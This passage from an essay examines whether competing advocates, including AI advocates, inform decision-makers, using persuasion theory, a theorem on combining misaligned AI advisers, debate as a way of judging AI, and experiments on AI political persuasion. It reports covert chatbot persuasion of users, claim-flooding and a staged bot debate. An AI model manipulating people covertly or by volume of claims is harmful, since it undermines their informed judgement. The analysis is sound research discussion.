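If the utility and the charity lobby equally hard, their efforts may cancel out and leave the senator no wiser. Premise 3 is that decision-makers learn from hearing rivals and so decide better. Free-speech law rests partly on the same idea. Economists have studied it since the 1980s with models in which biased advocates try to sway a decision-maker. Rivalry brings out the truth in many of these models, but the results depend on what the advocates can prove and how shrewdly the decision-maker listens.

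### Evidence the senator can check

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies advocates who can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Under that assumption, a shrewd senator may not need a second advocate. Suppose the utility has measured nitrogen dioxide in a hundred kitchens, and the result was low, medium or high. The utility would publish a low result, so if it says nothing, the senator can rule that out. A utility with a medium result should then publish too, because the senator would otherwise suspect a high one. The senator can therefore infer from silence that the result was high, even though the utility wanted to hide it.

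This works only if the senator knows that the measurements exist and which result the utility would prefer. A senator who reads nothing into the utility's silence will hear only good news about gas stoves. A rival advocate can help, since a charity with the same measurements would publish whatever the utility hid. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one advocate wants the decision-maker to know it.

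That condition can fail even when the advocates are opponents. Suppose a $60 electric hotplate would remove most of the fumes from a kitchen. If tenants bought hotplates, the utility would sell less gas and the charity would lose its best argument for the bill, so neither has a reason to mention them. Milgrom and Roberts also warn that competition is not always enough when the decision-maker is naive or badly informed. A chatbot could make the senator less naive, for example by listing the studies a gas company would normally have and pointing out which are missing. That would help even on a bill with only one advocate.

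### Paying partisans to dig

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed why two partisans may collect evidence better than one neutral investigator when nobody can see how hard they work and their pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a legislature can tighten its rules on gas stoves, relax them or leave them alone. It wants one search for evidence favouring tighter rules and another for evidence favouring looser ones. Each search costs $1,000 in effort and has a 40 per cent chance of finding evidence. If only one search succeeds, the legislature changes the rules in that direction. If both succeed or both fail, it leaves them alone.

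An advocate for tighter rules who searches wins when their search succeeds and their opponent's fails, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A bonus of about $4,170 for winning is enough to make searching worthwhile for either advocate. On average the legislature pays the two of them $2,000 in total, which just covers their costs.

A neutral investigator would get a bonus if the rules changed in either direction. Searching for evidence on one side gives a 40 per cent chance of a change. Searching on both sides raises it to only 48 per cent, because the second search sometimes turns up evidence that cancels out what the first one found. The bonus must therefore be at least $12,500 to justify the second search, which takes $1,000 of effort, and the legislature pays $6,000 on average. If each search had a 50 per cent chance of success, the second would not raise the chance of a change at all,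 and no bonus would be large enough.

This is one of the better arguments for preferring rival advocates to a neutral authority, but I think AI weakens it. If software cut the cost of a search to $10, the neutral investigator would cost $60 and the partisans $20, a difference too small to matter to a legislature. A log could also show whether an AI system had carried out both searches, so its effort would no longer be hidden. Hyun Song Shin gave another argument for advocates in 1998. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, he found that two opponents with separate pieces of evidence always produce more information than an investigator with one piece. A legislature could remove that advantage by asking the investigator to search twice.

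### Claims the senator cannot check

Advocates often know things they cannot prove. Suppose a senator is setting a state grant to help households buy electric stoves, and the right amount could be anything from nothing to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The stove fitters' association knows the right amount but always wants the state to pay $100 more. If the senator believed its figure, the association would add $100. If the senator expected this and subtracted $100, the association would add $200, so the senator can't rely on an exact figure.

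The association can still credibly say whether the right amount is above or below $300. The senator then pays $650 or $150, the middle of each range. If the right amount is exactly $300, the association would like $400, which is equally far from both payments. If the right amount is higher, the association prefers $650, and if it is lower, the association prefers $150, so it has no reason to lie. The senator learns only which range the right amount is in, which is much less than the association knows.

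Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, asked whether a second expert helps when the experts speak one after the other. They found that consulting the second is always worthwhile if the two are biased in opposite directions and never worthwhile if they are biased in the same direction. The senator should therefore hear from a taxpayers' group that wants a smaller grant rather than from a second association of fitters. One statement from each side still doesn't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can. This is a good reason for committees to let witnesses answer each other instead of only collecting their written submissions.

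The fitters' word has some value because they want a larger grant when a larger grant is right. The utility wants the stove bill to fail whatever the facts are, so the senator learns nothing from its unsupported word on whether to pass the bill. Many lobbyists are probably more like the utility than the fitters.

### Honest tests designed to persuade

An advocate can also steer a decision by choosing which test to run, without hiding or faking anything. The standard model is Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In this model, the advocate commits in advance to a rule for what it will report in each situation. The decision-maker knows the rule, updates their beliefs from the report by the laws of probability, and chooses the action that now looks best.

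Suppose the senator thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that gas stoves are safe, and will vote against the bill only if that chance rises to at least 50 per cent. The utility pays for a test that gas stoves will always pass if they are safe and will pass one time in three if they are not. In 100 such cases, the stoves would pass in 50 and be safe in 25 of those. A pass therefore raises the chance that they are safe to 50 per cent, just enough for the senator to vote against the bill.

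The utility wins half the time, although the stoves are safe only a quarter of the time. The senator knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly, but votes correctly in 75 cases out of 100 whether using the test or ignoring it.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much a person could gain from a single AI adviser in a similar position. The person tries to answer as many yes-or-no questions correctly as possible. The adviser knows the answers but tries to get the person to say yes as often as possible. If it does this as well as it can, its advice closes at most half the gap between the person's unaided score and a perfect one. Someone who would get 12 out of 20 right alone could expect 16 at best. When the questions are unrelated to one another, the advice adds nothing on average, as with the utility's test.

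### When rivals reveal less

A rival advocate can make it easier or harder for a decision-maker to learn the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies whose drugs each have a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can either let patients find out how well its drug works for them or reveal nothing.

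If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one does, it sells to 20 per cent and its silent rival sells to 40 per cent. If both do, each sells to 34 per cent. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would reveal everything and sell to more patients.

The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, because each then gains by exposing its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica found a general condition under which competition cannot leave the decision-maker with strictly less information than collusion would. Whatever the others reveal, each advocate must be able to add enough information on its own to produce any possible outcome that is more informative. Then, if collusion would have revealed more, at least one advocate would have gained from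 the extra information and could have supplied it. The guarantee is only relative to collusion, so the decision-maker may still not learn the whole truth.

Political opponents often do not meet this condition. If only the utility has records of leaks from its pipes, the charity cannot reveal the leaks. On this theory, the senator would learn more if a law opened the utility's records to its critics than if a second charity without access to them joined the debate.

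Competition can also reward haste. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news outlets choose between publishing immediately and checking the facts first. Good reporters check faster, so a late story can reveal that an outlet's reporters are weak. Unless the outlets care enough about accuracy, both publish without checking. An embargo until a fixed date would remove the reward for speed and make careful reporting more likely. A committee could similarly release all testimony on the same day, so that an AI advocate would gain no advantage from replying in seconds.

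### Several AI advisers, each biased differently

The most direct theoretical support for premise 3 comes from AI research. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a person could get the benefits of a perfectly aligned adviser, one with exactly the person's own aims, by consulting several misaligned ones.

Collina and colleagues study a game in which a user must choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. The user has some information that the advisers lack, such as a tenant's own symptoms, and the advisers have other information in common. Each adviser's provider first commits to a rule for how the adviser will respond to anything the user might say, much as a company trains a model and then releases it. The user sees the rules, questions each adviser privately over several rounds and picks an action. The providers all care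 which action the user picks, and each chooses its rule with the others in mind. The analysis focuses on the game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.

Everyone in the game has a utility function, which gives a score from 0 to 1 to each action under each possible set of facts. The convex hull of the providers' utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages, using weights that are never negative and add up to one. The main assumption is that one of these averages, after adding a constant, comes close to the user's own scores. In symbols, for every action a and set of facts y,

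|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where u is the user's utility function, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers', the w's are the weights, c is the constant and ε is the largest error. Nobody has to know the weights, which only have to exist.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company and biased towards that company's drugs. If all the companies take part and one's gain is the others' loss, the biases cancel out when the systems' aims are averaged, and the average matches the doctor's aim of treating the patient well. The biases don't cancel out if one company has no system.

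### Jobs, clean air and privacy

Suppose a citizen gives jobs and clean air equal weight. One advocate gives jobs a weight of 0.9 and clean air 0.1, while the other does the reverse. The advocates' weights average 0.5 for each goal, the same as the citizen's. Three versions of the stove policy might score as follows.

| Policy | Jobs | Clean air | Citizen | Jobs advocate | Clean-air advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
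| No bill | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Gradual replacement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Immediate ban | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Unlike the citizen, the advocates know what each policy would do. Suppose their conversation rules leave the citizen supporting no bill. If either advocate revealed everything, the citizen would switch to gradual replacement and gain 0.20. The clean-air advocate has a reason to tell the truth because it would gain 0.44 from the switch, while the jobs advocate would lose 0.04. If the citizen wrongly supported an immediate ban, the jobs advocate would have a reason to tell the truth instead.

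The advocates' gains and losses always average out to the citizen's own. So whenever the citizen would be better off knowing the truth, at least one advocate would be too, and would change its rule for what to tell the citizen. Rules that harm the citizen by hiding the truth therefore cannot be an equilibrium. The first theorem of Collina and colleagues builds mainly on this idea. If one perfectly aligned adviser could teach the citizen the best action, then in every equilibrium the citizen does at least as well as with that adviser, minus 2ε, where ε is the most the advocates' average can differ from the citizen's own score. The error counts twice because the average could overstate the citizen's score for one outcome and understate it for another.

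Now suppose that the citizen also cares about privacy and gives each concern a weight of one third. Suppose too that gradual replacement comes in two versions, identical except that one requires a smart meter that records when each household cooks. Neither advocate cares about privacy, so each gives the two versions the same score, and so does any mixture of the advocates. The citizen's scores for them differ by a third, so the best mixture must be wrong by at least a sixth about one of them, which makes 2ε at least a third. The meter lowers the citizen's score by a third, so the guarantee gives no protection against it.

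This can happen without either advocate lying, because neither has a reason to mention the meter. A third advocate that cared only about privacy would restore the guarantee, because an equal mix of the three advocates' interests would match the citizen's exactly. Premise 1 is about whether every interest has an advocate, but this theorem requires an advocate for every concern that matters to the person deciding, including concerns that no organised group shares.

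### Users who make mistakes or choose one adviser

Another theorem covers a user who honestly reports their current estimates in each round and tends to pick better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. This user still does nearly as well as they would with full information, provided that their information overlaps enough with the advisers' that each is less useful once the other is known. But with three actions to choose from, the formula requires about 900 trillion rounds to ensure that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the correct values 99 per cent of the time. This is a worst-case figure, so real conversations might get there far sooner, but the theorem guarantees little for a ten-minute conversation.

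In the last of the three main theorems, the user tests every adviser and then relies only on the best one. The user again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, but the result needs no assumption about how information overlaps or whether an aligned adviser could teach the best action. Rejected providers still care what the user does, so if the chosen adviser fell too far short, at least one of them would gain by offering a better one to replace it. Relying on one adviser is closer to how most people use AI, since few would question five assistants about one bill. But the user needs a good way to compare advisers, and a tenant can't first test each one on many stove bills.

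A decision-maker who combines reports from biased advisers also needs the advisers to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who thinks a defendant has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's utilities add up to the judge's. But suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer chooses a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then frees a guilty person in a third of all cases, despite hearing from both sides.

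### How well the condition holds up in tests

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AI models match people's preferences better than any single model. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, score 1,000 moral scenarios using a prompt that stood in for a human. The same model then scored them again using 100 rewordings of that prompt, which stood in for the misaligned advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers' scores had about 52 per cent less error than the best single adviser. In a similar test against real people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71 per cent. Mixtures of nine language models also came closer to individual Americans' answers in opinion polls than any single model did.

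These results are encouraging but don't establish the condition. In the moral test, the advisers were rewordings of the prompt they were meant to match. Mixtures also did better, though, when the prompts described different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. The tests also measured average error, while the condition as first stated limits the error for every action and set of facts, so a mixture could predict most of a citizen's opinions and still be badly wrong about smart meters.

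A separate set of simulations tested the version of the game in which the user picks one adviser. Up to six advisers each sent a single message, and the scores came from two invented tables and one based on film ratings. The user never did worse than the theory predicted and often did better. In most cases, the user did significantly better with two advisers than with one. Because the advisers were tables of numbers, the simulations check the mathematics but don't show how real AI systems would behave.

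### Busy senators with aims of their own

In most of the models, decision-makers have as much time as they need. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that no advocate in their model can drown out the others with useless messages, so the worst any of them can do is stay silent. In a real committee, the utility could disclose a damaging measurement on one page of a thousand. An aide with time to read 50 pages at random would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding it. Rivalry helps here, because the charity's AI system could read all thousand pages and tell the aide where to look. But if the utility's system marked a hundred harmless pages as urgent, the aide might never get to the right one.

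Many political claims are also forecasts, which nobody can check before the vote. If a utility says nothing about what rents will be in ten years, a senator can't treat its silence as suspicious, because no document exists for the utility to hide. Rival advocates could teach the senator a lot about how much nitrogen dioxide a stove gives off, but I expect them to teach much less about what the bill will do to rents.

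Bayesian persuasion and the theorems about AI advisers also require advocates to stick to the rules they announce. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when they might not. In one example, a central bank reports on the economy to a firm that is deciding how much to invest, but the country's leader may secretly replace the report. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely and the official report is right 75 per cent of the time. If the leader replaces one report in five with good news, a report of good times is right only two-thirds of the time. A firm that needs 75 per cent confidence to make a large investment will no longer make it.

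Collina and colleagues assume that providers commit, on the grounds that companies train a model at great expense and then release it in a fixed form. They expect this assumption to become less realistic as AI agents remember more and change over time. The assumption is already doubtful for an AI advocate in politics, because the utility can rewrite its advocate's instructions the night before a hearing without retraining the model. The commitment would be more believable if the utility published the instructions and let an outsider check them.

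Even a fully informed senator might not do what the citizen wants. The theorems' guarantees apply to the person who makes the decision, and senators have their own aims. Suppose the senator shares the jobs advocate's weights because the utility is the largest employer in the district. A senator who knows all the facts in the table will then choose no bill, which gives the citizen 0.50 instead of the 0.70 from gradual replacement. A senator who wrongly believed that gradual replacement would save more jobs would have served the citizen better. Voters also disagree with one another, whereas Collina and colleagues model a single user, or a group of users who all want the same thing.

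### Debate as a way to judge AI

AI researchers have used the same idea to help people judge answers they can't easily check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI systems, each trying only to win, take turns arguing about a question and a person picks the winner. Collina and colleagues describe the hope that honesty will be the best strategy because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Later theoretical work has looked for kinds of problems on which an honest system with limited computing power can win while asking people for only a few judgements.

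A debater that loses gets nothing, so lying is risky if the opponent can expose it. But a political advocate that fails to persuade one audience can try another. If the senator rejects the utility's story about power cuts, the utility can still tell it to voters. Debate also depends on people recognising a good refutation, and researchers have tested whether they can in experiments with human judges.

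## Experiments on AI persuasion and two-sided argument

In most of the models, the listener knows what each advocate wants and allows for it. Premise 3 holds only if real voters and officials do something similar. Researchers have run large experiments on how AI advocates change people's minds, but most give each person only one advocate. These one-sided experiments are still useful because they measure how much persuasion a rival would have to undo.

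### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports the hardest test so far of AI against human advocates, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an advocate for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI system, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a bot about a non-political topic.

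AI beat every group of human advocates, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the ten proposals, got about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

| Human advocates | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
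| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over it, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared: the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

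The likely reason is that faster writing allows more claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted AI. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, whether or not the claims were accurate.

This could be good or bad for human agency, depending on why extra claims persuade people. Each claim might add a reason, or a longer list might be more likely to include the reason that matters to a particular person. In either case, the tenant could still be weighing reasons. But people may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would mean the tenant is only counting claims. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

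In the fourth experiment, AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were small, and AI doesn't always increase giving. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people gave about the same whether they had discussed the decision with a chatbot, another person or nobody, even though they rated the chatbot more convincing than the human adviser. The difference may be due to the chatbots' instructions, since that one was there to advise and the one in the fundraising experiment was told to bring in donations.

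Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human advocates' effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the human advocates had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. Competing campaigns that want to use these effects therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote.

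### Chatbots for rival candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real contest in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

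The table shows how far apart the two groups ended up. Preference runs from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other. The last two columns show how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's bot than after talking to the rival's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for bots that were free to use facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference | Gap in votes for the more left-wing candidate | Gap in votes for the more right-wing candidate |
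|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 3.1 points (Harris) | 2.2 points (Trump) |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 8.4 points (Carney) | 9.8 points (Poilievre) |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 9.5 points (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 points (Nawrocki) |

Neither political side had a consistent advantage. In Poland, which candidate had the larger gap depended on the question, and it was Nawrocki when participants considered a run-off between the two men. The effects in the American experiment were much smaller than the others, perhaps because almost everyone already had a firm view of Donald Trump.

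Much of the bots' effect came from the evidence they gave. When Lin and colleagues told the bots to avoid facts, the gap in preference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This is encouraging for premise 3, which depends on people responding to reasons. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

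Rival bots may not cancel each other out even when they are equally persuasive. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump bot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris bot had almost the same effect on Harris supporters. Neither bot significantly affected how likely the other side's supporters were to vote. If everyone had talked to both bots, the changes in preference might have offset each other while turnout rose on both sides. This is a guess, because each participant talked to only one bot.

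### Getting voters to listen

It is more useful to compare these effects with those of a political advertisement than with no message at all, since a campaign without a chatbot would spend the money on something else. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, May 2025) found that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign videos in two experiments with 10,417 participants, covering immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. In the first, a chatbot that argued for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them 0.35. In the second, advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as the chatbot or slightly more so.

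Less than a year later, three members of the same team got a different result with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On the same immigration question, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for a video advertisement. The advertisement figure is an adjusted estimate from the earlier research, because the video failed to play. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Instructions to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models less persuasive, so the Canadian and Polish results on facts may not apply to every model.

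All of these participants were taking a survey and had a reason to keep typing. In the peer review file for the election experiments, one referee objected that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Real campaigns also have to find such people first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues included the cost of finding them in 2025 and estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but they thought ordinary methods were far easier to scale up.

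At the response rates that vendors reported before the 2026 midterms, a charity that texted 100,000 voters could expect only 500 to 2,000 conversations of ten or more texts. Even if these conversations worked as well as the ones in the 2026 experiments, they would persuade roughly 70 to 400 people, and many of those people would return to their earlier views.

A company that supplies people's everyday AI assistant already has an audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether such a company could secretly change its users' political views. The study gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's bot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that this was its purpose. A second group had an ordinary bot, and a third had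 an ordinary bot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

That 21 points is close to what Chen, Kalla and Le found on immigration, so an unusually weak chatbot probably does not explain the gap between covert and open persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. This is reassuring about a company that slants its assistant's small talk, but less so when a user asks the assistant how a bill will affect their rent, since the user has then started the political conversation. Even 1 point can matter, since among 10 million voters it would be 100,000 people who did not know that anyone was trying to change their minds.

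Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should have shown up outside experiments by now, and thinks they have not. But small effects would be hard to spot in an election where both sides used the same tools, because two campaigns could each win 50,000 voters from the other without changing the result.

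### Do people argue back?

Someone who hears only one advocate can still make the other side's case by objecting, but people seem to object less when the advocate is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and some to a person, but an AI system wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in trying to persuade something whose position was fixed.

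This effect may be weaker in politics. In one of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, some chatbots introduced themselves as human and others as AI, which made no difference to how persuasive they were. Knowing the advocate's purpose seems to matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares two kinds of notice in conversations about 60 British policy proposals. A label did little, but disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by an estimated 2 points or more on every proposal.

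A rival could give such a warning, which is one way competition might protect the tenant. But the same tactic also works against an advocate who is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions. Its instructions were to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to make up evidence. Some participants first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. These participants pushed back more, and the bot's effect fell by 28 per cent. If the charity's bot is giving accurate figures on nitrogen dioxide, the utility may find it easier to call the bot partisan than to answer the figures, and voters would learn less than if the utility had stayed out of the debate.

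### Hearing both sides

The clearest evidence that people learn from rival AI advocates concerns questions of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of these judges shared the scientific mainstream's view of the disease and half were sceptical of that view. Each judge gave an initial answer, took part in three rounds of discussion and answered again. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the judge could question either. In another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

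Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how likely they were to be right. The advantage was largest for mainstream judges, who were 15 points more accurate after debates than after sessions with one adviser. For sceptical judges, the difference was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

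Debate mainly protects people from being persuaded to abandon a correct answer. When a judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of single-adviser sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing a single adviser argue for the truth, and 37 per cent of the time after hearing one argue for a falsehood. After a debate, they were right 70 per cent of the time. On these numbers, a single adviser would lead judges to the right answer more often than a debate would if the adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, and perhaps at a lower rate if people knew its record and trusted it accordingly. This supports adversarial pluralism where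 nobody can find a reliable authority, but it favours relying on an independent laboratory for a question such as how much nitrogen dioxide a stove gives off, which the laboratory would nearly always get right.

The judges also had conditions that voters seldom get. They heard both sides at once, from equally capable advocates who could cite reference material and answer each other. They were judging questions of fact, and nobody could check a value judgment, such as whether cleaner air is worth a higher rent, in the same way.

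The best-known evidence on questions of value predates chatbots. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, which describes experiments on whether to limit urban growth and whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Participants read arguments that each stressed one consideration, such as preserving open space or the economic cost of limiting growth. Some read one side and some read both, and the researchers varied the arguments' strength and frequency.

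Competition between arguments changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it. An argument's strength affected people's opinions more than how often they heard it. When people heard strong arguments on both sides, the arguments tended to offset each other, and opinions stayed closer to people's own values. A weak argument had little effect against a strong one and could even backfire.

This need not conflict with the finding that AI wins by making more claims, because repeating one argument is different from adding new ones. Together, the results suggest that the utility would gain little by sending the tenant the same message ten times, but might gain a lot by raising ten separate worries about the bill when the charity had time to answer only three.

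No published experiment appears to have exposed the same voters to rival AI political advocates. The closest is probably *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Bots that argued for a theory increased belief in it, and later corrections reversed the effect. So a second message can undo the first, at least on average. But the researchers made sure that participants received the correction, whereas a campaign has no duty to send one to the people its rival has misled.

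Seeing two AI systems interact could also sway people for poor reasons. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants watched an AI system try to persuade both them and a second AI system. They rated the persuader as more persuasive when the second system seemed to give in than when it held out, although neither version differed significantly from a control condition. A company could exploit this by staging a debate between two of its own bots in which one concedes.

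### What an average of zero can hide

If people in an experiment heard both the utility's bot and the charity's, average support for the stove bill could stay the same even though many of them had changed their minds, like the 2,000 residents of the town with two bots.

In a smaller experiment before a 2024 Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue against the views of people who felt strongly about the issue. Compared with control groups, support rose by 14.8 points among the 99 strong opponents and fell by 5.6 points among the 209 strong supporters. The average change across both groups was a rise of only about 1 point, which on its own would suggest that the chatbots had almost no effect.

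The same problem can arise within a group. Nobody can observe what one tenant would have thought without the bots, so an experiment can only compare groups. The two groups' averages match whether the bots changed nobody's opinion or moved half the tenants up and half down by the same amount. The spread of the changes is more informative. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point scale normally vary between two surveys with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the bots push half the people up by 10 points and half down by 10, independently of that variation, the standard deviation of the changes rises to about 14, which a large experiment would easily detect. If they push people by only 3 points each way, it rises to 10.4 and could go unnoticed.

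Polarisation can also change while the average opinion stays the same, because two camps can move closer together. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that the effects lasted a month.

Opinion shifts in both directions aren't always a sign of manipulation, either. After hearing both bots, a tenant with asthma might become keener on the stove bill and a restaurant owner less keen, because each has learned how it affects them. The average change could be zero even though the debate had worked as supporters of premise 3 hope. The same average could come from a scare story that frightened some people and an accusation that shamed others. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to know what each person cared about before the conversation and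 check whether their opinion of the bill came to fit those concerns better.

### The missing experiment

A test of premise 3 on voters would randomly assign people to at least seven groups.

| Group hears | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A chat about something non-political | How much opinions change anyway |
| The utility's AI advocate | The effect of one side alone |
| The charity's AI advocate | The effect of the other side alone |
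| The utility's, then the charity's | Whether the last word wins |
| The charity's, then the utility's | Whether the first impression wins |
| Both in one conversation, free to answer each other | Whether rebuttal helps |
| Two advocates for the same side | Whether any benefit comes from opposition or just from hearing more |

Half of the last group would hear two advocates for the bill and half would hear two against it. Without this group, an improvement after hearing both sides might only mean that people learn more in 28 minutes than in 14. A second round could make the sides unequal by applying Hackenburg and colleagues' limit on speed and length to the charity's bot but not the utility's.

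Before the conversations, participants would rank what matters to them, such as rent, health or choice of stove. Afterwards, and again a month later, they would give their opinion of the bill, answer factual questions about it and try to state the best argument for each side. If people who heard both sides knew more and held opinions that better matched their own priorities, premise 3 would have passed a serious test, whether or not the average opinion changed.

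The experiment would have to be large. With 2,306 American participants, Lin and colleagues measured a gap of 2.9 points with a margin of error of about 0.9. Measuring a 1-point difference between two groups, such as the two orders of speaking, with the same relative precision would take about 19,000 people for that comparison alone. A field experiment would also have to let people ignore either bot, because voters who answer only the side they already like don't hear both sides.

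Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public taking part online, but premise 3 also covers the senator and the aides who read the testimony. They know more about the bill and expect lobbyists to be biased, which should help them, but they have far less than 14 minutes for each advocate.

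## Does competition keep AI advocates honest?

Premise 4 is that advocates with rivals get punished for lying. The charity has a motive to look for lies in the utility's case, and a senator who learns of one may stop listening to the utility. On this argument, a lie is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do to the liar. AI advocacy could change all three quantities.

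### What a lobbyist has to lose

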